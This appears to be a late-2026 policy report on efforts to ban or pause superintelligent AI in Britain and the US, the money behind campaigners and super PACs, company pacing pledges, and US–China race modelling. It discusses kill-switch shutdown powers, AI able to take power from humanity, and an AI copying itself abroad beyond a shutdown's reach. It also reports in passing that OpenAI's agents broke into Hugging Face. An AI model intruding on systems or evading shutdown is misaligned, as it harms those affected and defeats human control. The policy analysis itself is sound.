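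The draft applies only to work done in Britain, including projects where a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens there. It would probably cover a training run that Google DeepMind's researchers in London designed and managed on computers in Iowa, but it wouldn't cover one that OpenAI carried out entirely in the United States. Some companies would probably move researchers out of Britain in response, which would keep the work out of the country without making anyone safer from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

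### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

To address that problem, ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty that bans superintelligence everywhere and restricts its precursors. The agreement should include inspections, let other countries join later, and allow members to put pressure on countries that stay out. Britain would have to hold or co-host a meeting of ministers at least once every six months and give Parliament a yearly report on the negotiations.

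British law cannot make China or the United States sign an agreement, and a court would find it very hard to judge whether a minister had tried hard enough. The yearly report is more useful because it would give MPs a regular chance to ask what the government had done.

The draft would also require the government to plan for the possibility that someone builds a superintelligence abroad. The plans would cover the armed forces, the police and the continuity of government, and officials would have to rehearse them at least every six months.

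### The government's reply and the second reading

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government refused to support the ban. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were nevertheless "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks.

MPs first debate a private member's bill at second reading, when they decide whether they agree with its general purpose. These bills share a small number of Fridays each year, and many never get a debate. If time runs out before MPs reach a bill, one member can block it by shouting "object". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the date of this bill's second reading as 13 November 2026 and expected the bill to go little further without government support. The outcome is unconfirmed, but the bill almost certainly didn't pass its second reading, because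 a Commons vote to ban superintelligence would have been news around the world.

The bill will lapse unless both Houses pass it before the parliamentary session ends. Sobel or another MP could reintroduce it, but it would face the same obstacles.

The prime minister has since moved closer to Sobel's diagnosis. At the end of November, Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which he called "a dangerous tipping point". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants countries to agree on four guardrails: humans must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

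Burnham's tipping point is what ControlAI's draft bill calls an accelerant. The bill would make it a crime, whereas Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered to have the AI Security Institute evaluate their models. A company could follow Burnham's advice and still hand its research over to AI, provided it could show that people remained in control. But an international agreement that made Burnham's first guardrail legally binding might restrict much the same research as the bill.

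### When did Sanders introduce the American bill?

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but that was the date of the announcement. A press release from Sanders' office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the legislation as "forthcoming".

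The definition changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that the frontier models of 2026 already met that standard, since they match skilled people at programming, mathematics and much else.

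By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed their definition of superintelligence. Their press release from that day, which the Orlando Advocate also published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or one that is capable of destroying humanity or taking power from it, including by overthrowing the federal government. The second test resembles the British definition but requires greater harm. Disabling the police might be enough to meet the British definition, but it wouldn't by itself disempower humanity.

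The wording still leaves room for argument. A model might beat nearly everyone at office work but be unable to look after a child or repair a boiler, so whether it exceeds humans in "most domains" depends on how a court divides up human ability. "Cognitive" tasks are only somewhat easier to list. The bill's further prohibitions may matter sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Casar said the bill would also immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of human researchers.

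### A pause at 10²⁵ operations

Sanders and Casar's legislation would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Chips can do arithmetic in either form, so counting both would stop a company from avoiding the limit by switching between them. The head of a new federal department would adjust the threshold every year.

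A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would be just over the line:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer could get under the limit by using 8 trillion tokens instead, which would bring the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴. Some companies would probably do this, much as employers keep staff numbers just below the level at which extra duties apply.

The same sum works for models whose developers have published the figures. GPT-4's developer has not, so its total is an outside estimate.

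| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Operations | At or above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Unpublished | Unpublished | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

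DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for each token. Someone who put the total into the formula would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model was covered.

DeepSeek-V3 also shows how quickly better training methods weaken a fixed compute threshold. It rivalled or beat the original GPT-4 on many tests with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. The yearly adjustment could fix this, but only if the head of the department was willing to lower the threshold and keep extending the law to smaller companies.

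Companies mostly keep the training compute of their current frontier models secret, but GPT-4 probably passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so the leading models of 2026 are almost certainly well over that. The pause would therefore affect every frontier developer in the United States.

During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or release one that was not already released. People could presumably keep using existing versions of ChatGPT. But companies also use fine-tuning to correct faults. If a company discovered that its model gave useful advice on making a virus, it might be unable to retrain the model to refuse, though it could still add a filter or withdraw the model. A well-drafted pause would need an exception for safety repairs.

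The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Full staffing would be hard to achieve, as large government departments nearly always have vacancies. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it, but it took over existing agencies. This department would have to recruit AI specialists who could earn far more in industry. A president could prolong the pause by hiring slowly, or try to shorten it by rushing out weak rules, although the Senate would have to confirm someone to run the department before it could issue them.

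### Approval and penalties

After the pause, companies would need federal authorisation to develop an advanced model and approval to deploy it. Officials could inspect models before release and monitor them at every stage. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Scientists on an advisory board would give technical advice, but the government would make the decisions.

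This is close to the licensing system that PauseAI wants from a world agency, though limited to one country.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The prison terms seem aimed at company decision-makers and people working outside any company. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

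Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", in which the government would dissolve the company, cancel its charter and bar it from ever doing business again. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the offence. This is a credible threat to a small AI developer, but prosecutors would be very reluctant to seek it against Google, because dissolving Google would also close a search engine, an email service and a large part of the world's online advertising. Prison for executives is probably the stronger deterrent at the biggest companies.

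The American bill would make it national policy to stop anyone from building superintelligence anywhere, using treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. Unlike the British draft, it would bar domestic companies from going past a fixed limit while negotiations continued. If talks with China failed, the American government would have to decide whether to keep restricting its own companies unilaterally.

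### Emergency powers to switch systems off

Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. The risk could come from an uncontrolled AI or from a hostile government using AI to attack Britain, so the power would be useful even to people who don't believe in superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that the amendment could also be the first measure to define superintelligence in law.

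The supporters described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* cover a wide political range, from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Desmond Swayne. Under the amendment, a shutdown would work like this:

1. Data centres install equipment that lets them cut off AI systems, and hold regular emergency exercises.
2. If a minister decides to order a shutdown, the government gives the operator as much notice as possible.
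3. The operator can challenge the decision in the High Court.
4. After an incident, the data centre has to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before it can reopen.

Preparing for a shutdown is the best part of the plan, because an operator that has never practised may not know which of its machines are running the dangerous system. Shutting down the whole building could cut off hospitals and banks that use the same data centre. Notice and court challenges protect businesses against a careless minister, but some attacks are over in minutes, and even an urgent overnight hearing would be too slow to stop them.

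A British minister can't switch off a data centre in Virginia. But Britain could deal by itself with Andrea Miotti's example of criminals using British data centres for a cyberattack, so Mondaq goes too far in concluding that a kill switch can only be effective if countries agree on when and how to use it. The switch would still do little against a system that had already copied itself abroad. Sobel acknowledged in PoliticsHome that the power has limits and used them to argue for banning superintelligence as well.

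Sobel also noted that American politicians were considering similar powers after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The table compares the main proposals. It gives only the name of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan American bill of July 2026, because the bill's terms are unconfirmed.

| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | What would justify it | Limits on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
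| Sobel's amendment | A British minister | A catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | Notice, challenge in the High Court |
| Lord Clement-Jones's amendment | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ControlAI's draft bill | The Home Secretary | A dangerous skill that is close to threatening British security | Six months at a time; reasons to Parliament for each renewal |
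| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The new federal department | A potentially dangerous system | Unconfirmed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary act earliest, even if nobody had broken the law and the dangerous skill was only approaching a risky level. This makes sense if waiting for proof could be fatal. But it would also let one politician close a profitable business based on a forecast, so the time limit and the report to Parliament are important.

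### Prospects at the end of 2026

Sobel's amendment had better prospects than his bill in one respect, because it would change a government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will very probably pass in some form. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* listed it at report stage in the Commons in May, and peers were examining it by the autumn. Sobel urged them to adopt his proposal.

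Peers also proposed other changes to the bill. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on legal powers for the AI Security Institute, and Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience. The Lords could add a shutdown power against the government's wishes, but the government could then use its Commons majority to remove it. It is unconfirmed whether the Lords had voted on Clement-Jones's amendment by December.

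| Measure | Last confirmed status | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Second reading set for 13 November; outcome unconfirmed | Very small without government support |
| Shutdown amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government opposed | Small unless ministers change their minds |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both chambers | None before January 2027; small afterwards |
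| AI Kill Switch Act | Unconfirmed | Unclear |

The American ban went to the Senate's commerce committee and the House's oversight committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass under the Republican majorities of the time. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again.

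Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda from the first day. They will still need Republican votes to pass the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the ban, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat supported the override, Sanders would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

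Trump has given little sign that he would sign the bill. Its approval system centres on mandatory licensing before new models are released, which one of his executive orders rules out. Narrower measures have more Republican support. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

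## Who pays for the campaigns, who opposes them, and where do AI companies stand?

People who made their money in technology pay for much of the campaigning on both sides. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gets money from a cryptocurrency fortune. Public First Action's biggest known donor is the AI company Anthropic, while investors in OpenAI fund the network that opposes the group. PauseAI has far less money and spent under $600,000 in its first three years.

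### What the groups have to spend

FLI owes most of its wealth to Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It received cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021 and started a $25 million grants programme that July. Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015, mostly for research grants. In 2024 FLI spent $17 million, about 28 times what PauseAI spent in three years.

Some of FLI's money reaches other campaigners. In 2025 PauseAI announced a grant from FLI and advertised four paid jobs. By mid-2026 its leaders were warning that its money would last only until October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. With $3.5 million it could have run its first paid advertising. PauseAI was still working in November, but who funded that work is unconfirmed.

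PauseAI US faced a similar problem. Elmore (2024) told potential donors in November that the group had money only until the end of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it several early grants, but nothing in the main round. Most of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent roughly $5 million to $8 million a year from 2019 to 2024. In December 2025 it asked the public for $6 million, and Tallinn's fund offered to match the first $1.6 million.

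ControlAI's budget and donors are unconfirmed. Small British companies can publish accounts that leave out their income, and ControlAI's American arm can keep its donors private. ControlAI probably spent at least $1 million in 2025, judging by the size of its staff.

| Group | Known figure | Period | Known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 spent | 2023 to mid-2026 | FLI and others |
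| PauseAI US | Unconfirmed | | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| ControlAI | Unconfirmed | | Unconfirmed |
| FLI | $665.8 million received; $17 million spent | 2021; 2024 | Vitalik Buterin, Elon Musk |
| MIRI | $5–8 million spent a year | 2019 to 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund and others |
| Center for AI Safety | Over $12 million from one foundation | Total reported in 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
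| Public First Action | $80 million raised | By autumn 2026 | Anthropic gave half |

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, so he has a financial stake in a company that the campaigners want to restrain. He would probably lose money if governments halted frontier development, which makes it hard to argue that he campaigns for profit. The groups he supports might still hesitate to criticise Anthropic, but FLI apparently doesn't, since it accused the company of recklessness in November 2026.

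David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, made the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

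The foundation has paid for a lot of work on AI risk, but the poll is poor evidence that it changed public opinion. The polling firm Ipsos had found almost the same gap by early 2022, with 78% in China and 35% in the United States. PauseAI and ControlAI didn't exist then, and American opinion became slightly more favourable to AI over the next two years.

### Is Irreplaceable a grassroots group?

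Critics accuse Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout, of astroturfing (passing off a sponsor's campaign as a spontaneous public movement). Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* makes the most detailed case. Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week, a rate of more than $100,000 a year. Each was to coordinate about a dozen university campuses, build political partnerships and run a programme for online creators. The group's website mentions an Education Fund and an Action Fund but names no donors.

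Protos also connects the group to the Center for AI Safety. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist for Irreplaceable, also works for the centre. The day before the group's launch, the founder of a fellowship for AI safety communicators told other effective altruists that Irreplaceable had come out of the centre. This is fairly good evidence of a connection, because the founder was welcoming the group and had no reason to embarrass it. But it doesn't show that the centre funds or directs Irreplaceable.

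Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who incorporated Humans First, also worked at the Center for AI Safety, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. If both accounts are right, people from the centre helped start one group that now appeals to conservatives and another that appeals to unions and climate activists. The centre publicly supports some campaigns. In October it announced its support for Team Human, whose online creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them.

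A movement can pay organisers and still be genuine. Trade unions do it, and PauseAI would like to do more of it. The people who joined the walkout often had their own reasons. A teachers' union leader in Massachusetts demanded "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). At Florida A&M University, students organising with Dream Defenders were mainly worried about surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. The participants' concerns look genuine, but the demand to freeze AI came from the national organisers.

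Whether Irreplaceable has replied to the charge is unconfirmed. David Green, an organiser in Boston, came close to answering it when he said that politicians needed to hear from a "focused grassroots effort", "which is what we're trying to build here". That seems about right, since Irreplaceable is a professional campaign that has attracted some real supporters and hopes to attract more. Its strongest critics overstate their case, but they are right to ask who funds it, which the group could easily disclose.

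### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes most state regulation of AI, copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars helping candidates of both parties who were friendly to the industry and punishing those who were hostile to it. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants a single set of light national rules that would override state laws. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who had been Fairshake's spokesman, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

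The network has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart created Public First to counter this network. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First's wider network. But Anthropic stipulated that its donation not be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

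If the condition barred Public First from spending any of Anthropic's money on elections, it had about $40 million left for them, but it says it put more than $63 million into the midterms. Public First may have raised more later, or included AI policy advertisements that don't legally count as election spending. The condition is also weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic's money can cover salaries and research while other donors pay for election advertising.

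Common Dreams (2026) reported in August that Leading the Future was projected to spend $200 million on the midterms. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First outspent it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on primaries, from federal records | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
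| Total for the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives the figure for Leading the Future's spending on primaries. Public First's figure is the rest of the $50.7 million that Sledge found for both networks. The totals are larger partly because they cover the general election, and they may also include state races and advertisements that don't support a particular candidate.

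Critics accuse Leading the Future of hiding some of its activities. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, criticised Build American AI after WIRED reported that the nonprofit had used outside firms to court left-leaning social media influencers, and that the resulting advertisements did not disclose who had paid for them. Tech Oversight also blamed Leading the Future for a fake news site that used AI to pose as reporters. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes one of these supposed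 reporters, "Michael Chen" of Acutus, a site that had accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism" after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

Tech Oversight and PauseAI both oppose the network, so independent confirmation would help. PauseAI goes further than Tech Oversight and says the trail appears to lead to OpenAI. According to Obsolete, OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no money or other support. Both statements could be true, since Brockman gave his own money. But voters and OpenAI's staff could hardly be expected to ignore that he is the company's president.

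### What the money achieved in the 2026 elections

The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent opponent without gaining a clear supporter.

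Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the victory. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he wouldn't give again. The same month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

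By then AI-funded groups had mostly stopped spending on close races. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. The main exception was South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to the network, spent $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

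| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked super PAC: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), in the primaries. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
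| Texas 35th District | Public First: $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz (Republican) | De La Cruz lost |
| California, Scott Wiener's House race | Public First: at least $3 million for Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future: over $2 million for Byron Donalds (Republican) | Donalds won |

Wiener wrote California's frontier AI law. Manny Rutinel, who also won a House seat with Public First's support, helped design Colorado's AI law. Their experience writing such laws may matter more in Congress than their two extra votes.

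Leading the Future had a higher success rate than the other network (85% to 59%), but it mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its help. Both networks backed Kevin Hern, a Republican, for the Senate in Oklahoma.

Donors also can't rely on winning candidates to do what they want. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after accepting help from Leading the Future. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

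Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *US midterm election results 2026* (The Indian Express, 2026) gave them at least 228 House seats and 54 Senate seats on the morning after the election, and later counts were higher. Carson told Politico that Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026).

One race can't show that. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since the Great Depression. The Straits Times' *Democrats seize Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump* (2026) attributes the result mainly to the war with Iran, the cost of living and anger at the president. Republicans with money from Public First also tended to lose, so a candidate's party probably mattered much more than which AI network had helped them. Data centres may have hurt Graham, but voters can oppose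 a data centre without caring about frontier models.

The result makes it harder for the industry to frighten politicians. Other donors also spent far more, including Musk, who put over $445 million into the election. But Leading the Future has an easier job than its opponents, because it only needs to stop a bill in one chamber or weaken it. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network ended the election with just over $20 million and intends to spend again in 2028.

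### Why company leaders and employees asked for pacing

Some of the strongest calls to slow AI down came from inside AI companies. More than 1,200 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally.

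Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, which it could carry out alone. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

An evaluator inside a company can discover a dangerous ability before the public does, and can tell whether managers are ignoring it. But hosting evaluators doesn't commit a company to training models more slowly. The second proposal would do more to slow development but would be much harder to carry out. Rival companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law, so they would probably want the government's permission first. They would also need to know that their competitors had slowed down.

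This gives company leaders a plausible reason to ask for help while carrying on as before, but a leader who never intends to slow down can give the same reason. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI would reject even a sincere commitment to pacing.

### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

President Trump rejected binding limits within days of Amodei's essay. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

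On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

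The accord and the Illinois law both call for an outside audit, but Illinois can fine a company that doesn't have one. A company that broke the accord would risk only embarrassment and the president's anger. The accord also doesn't limit how powerful a model may be or how soon a company may train the next one. It is probably most useful to campaigners as a public admission by six large companies that they need outside checks.

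### Have the companies accepted the campaigners' case?

Campaigners can argue that the companies now agree with them about the danger. Sceptics have long replied that talk of extinction is marketing that makes a product sound powerful, or an attempt to get regulations that keep out competitors. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, answers that companies discourage current employees from discussing these risks in public, mostly through cultural pressure. A company that wanted to advertise by frightening people would encourage its employees to talk. Some of the most worried employees also resign. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

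This is a strong argument against the marketing theory. It is weaker against the theory about regulation, because a company might want its staff to keep quiet about extinction while its lobbyists negotiate a convenient law.

The state laws that Anthropic and OpenAI backed are better explained by companies supporting modest rules to avoid strict ones than by companies trying to hold back start-ups. These laws burden the companies that supported them much more than any start-up, and they largely require what the big developers were already doing. Common Dreams, which is hostile to the industry, says OpenAI has also lobbied to stop states from writing their own AI rules and to gain immunity from lawsuits when someone uses AI to cause mass deaths.

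AI companies differ too much for one explanation to cover them all. Anthropic has given tens of millions of dollars to a group that wants tougher regulation. That is a lot to spend just to look responsible, but Anthropic would also benefit from rules that slowed its rivals. Meta started its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). OpenAI's president paid for attacks on a politician who wrote an AI safety law, and many OpenAI employees objected. A few months after he paid for them, the company's chief executive endorsed pacing AI development.

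Amodei and Altman seem to have accepted much of what campaigners say about the danger, but not the same remedy. Under the state laws, the accord and the promise about evaluators, each company still decides for itself whether to train its next model. No frontier developer is confirmed to support the Sanders or Sobel bill. If Congress considers a federal licensing system in 2027, the companies will have to say whether they would let a regulator refuse them a licence.

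## Would a slowdown imposed by governments work?

The heads of several AI companies say they would like to slow down but can't do it alone. Campaigners take them at their word and ask governments to make every company slow down together. Their case has four premises:

1. Companies may soon build AI systems that nobody can control, and the damage could be permanent.
2. Safety research is progressing more slowly than the abilities of the systems.
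3. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so competition keeps even worried companies going.
4. Only governments can stop all the companies at once, through laws at home and a treaty abroad.

They conclude that governments should slow or halt frontier development until researchers know how to keep such systems under control.

Nobody can know in advance whether companies will soon build uncontrollable systems. A slowdown can still make sense as a precaution, but the case for it also depends on researchers using the extra time well. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's agreement, think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Someone who accepts all four premises can still oppose a slowdown if they expect it to fail in practice or do more harm than good.

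### Would China go ahead anyway?

The most common objection is that China would keep developing AI while the United States paused. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

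Some researchers doubt that the Chinese government is in this race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the national race as largely a Western fiction, because the companies racing to build AGI are mostly American and are competing with each other. These doubts weaken the case for racing, but a Chinese company could still overtake American companies that had stopped, even if its government had never meant to race.

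A country that stopped alone would probably keep its lead for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. It uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader halted. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower copies much of the leader's work, and has less to copy as it gets closer. MIRI's team expects China to need only about six months.

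In Gan's model, a country that slows its own AI development can even increase the danger. One rule slows the leading country whenever the monthly risk from its AI reaches a ceiling. Under this rule, the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%, but the chance that either country's AI causes one rises from 80% to 97%. The rule delays the leader late in development, when the systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems with less safety research. These percentages come from a scenario that assumes AI is extremely dangerous, and they are useful for comparing policies but are not forecasts.

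Most campaigners reply that they want both countries to stop. Rendall and colleagues add that racing is also dangerous, since the United States might lose, either side might start a war for fear of being overtaken, and the winner might lose control of the AI it built. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

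Whether China would agree to a slowdown is uncertain. In 2024 its negotiators dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

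In September 2026 the United States and China went a little further and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence. The White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The result of that meeting is unconfirmed. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to warn each other about accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, but not to negotiate broad rules. One of them, the former White House official Chris McGuire, thought current relations might not allow much more.

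### When stopping serves a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues argue that a country could want a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for such a moratorium. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

Their game has two players, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. The payoffs work like this:

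- A country that wins safely gets 1.
- A country that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both countries suffer a cost, *C*, which can be greater than 1.

A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes this risk, but racing is faster. In the main version of the game, a country that races against an equal that pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

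The table shows one country's average payoff when the two countries are equal, the winner takes everything, and *C* is 4. The 4 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure *C*.

| | The other country races | The other country pauses |
|---|---|---|
| This country races | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| This country pauses | −0.31 | 0.50 |

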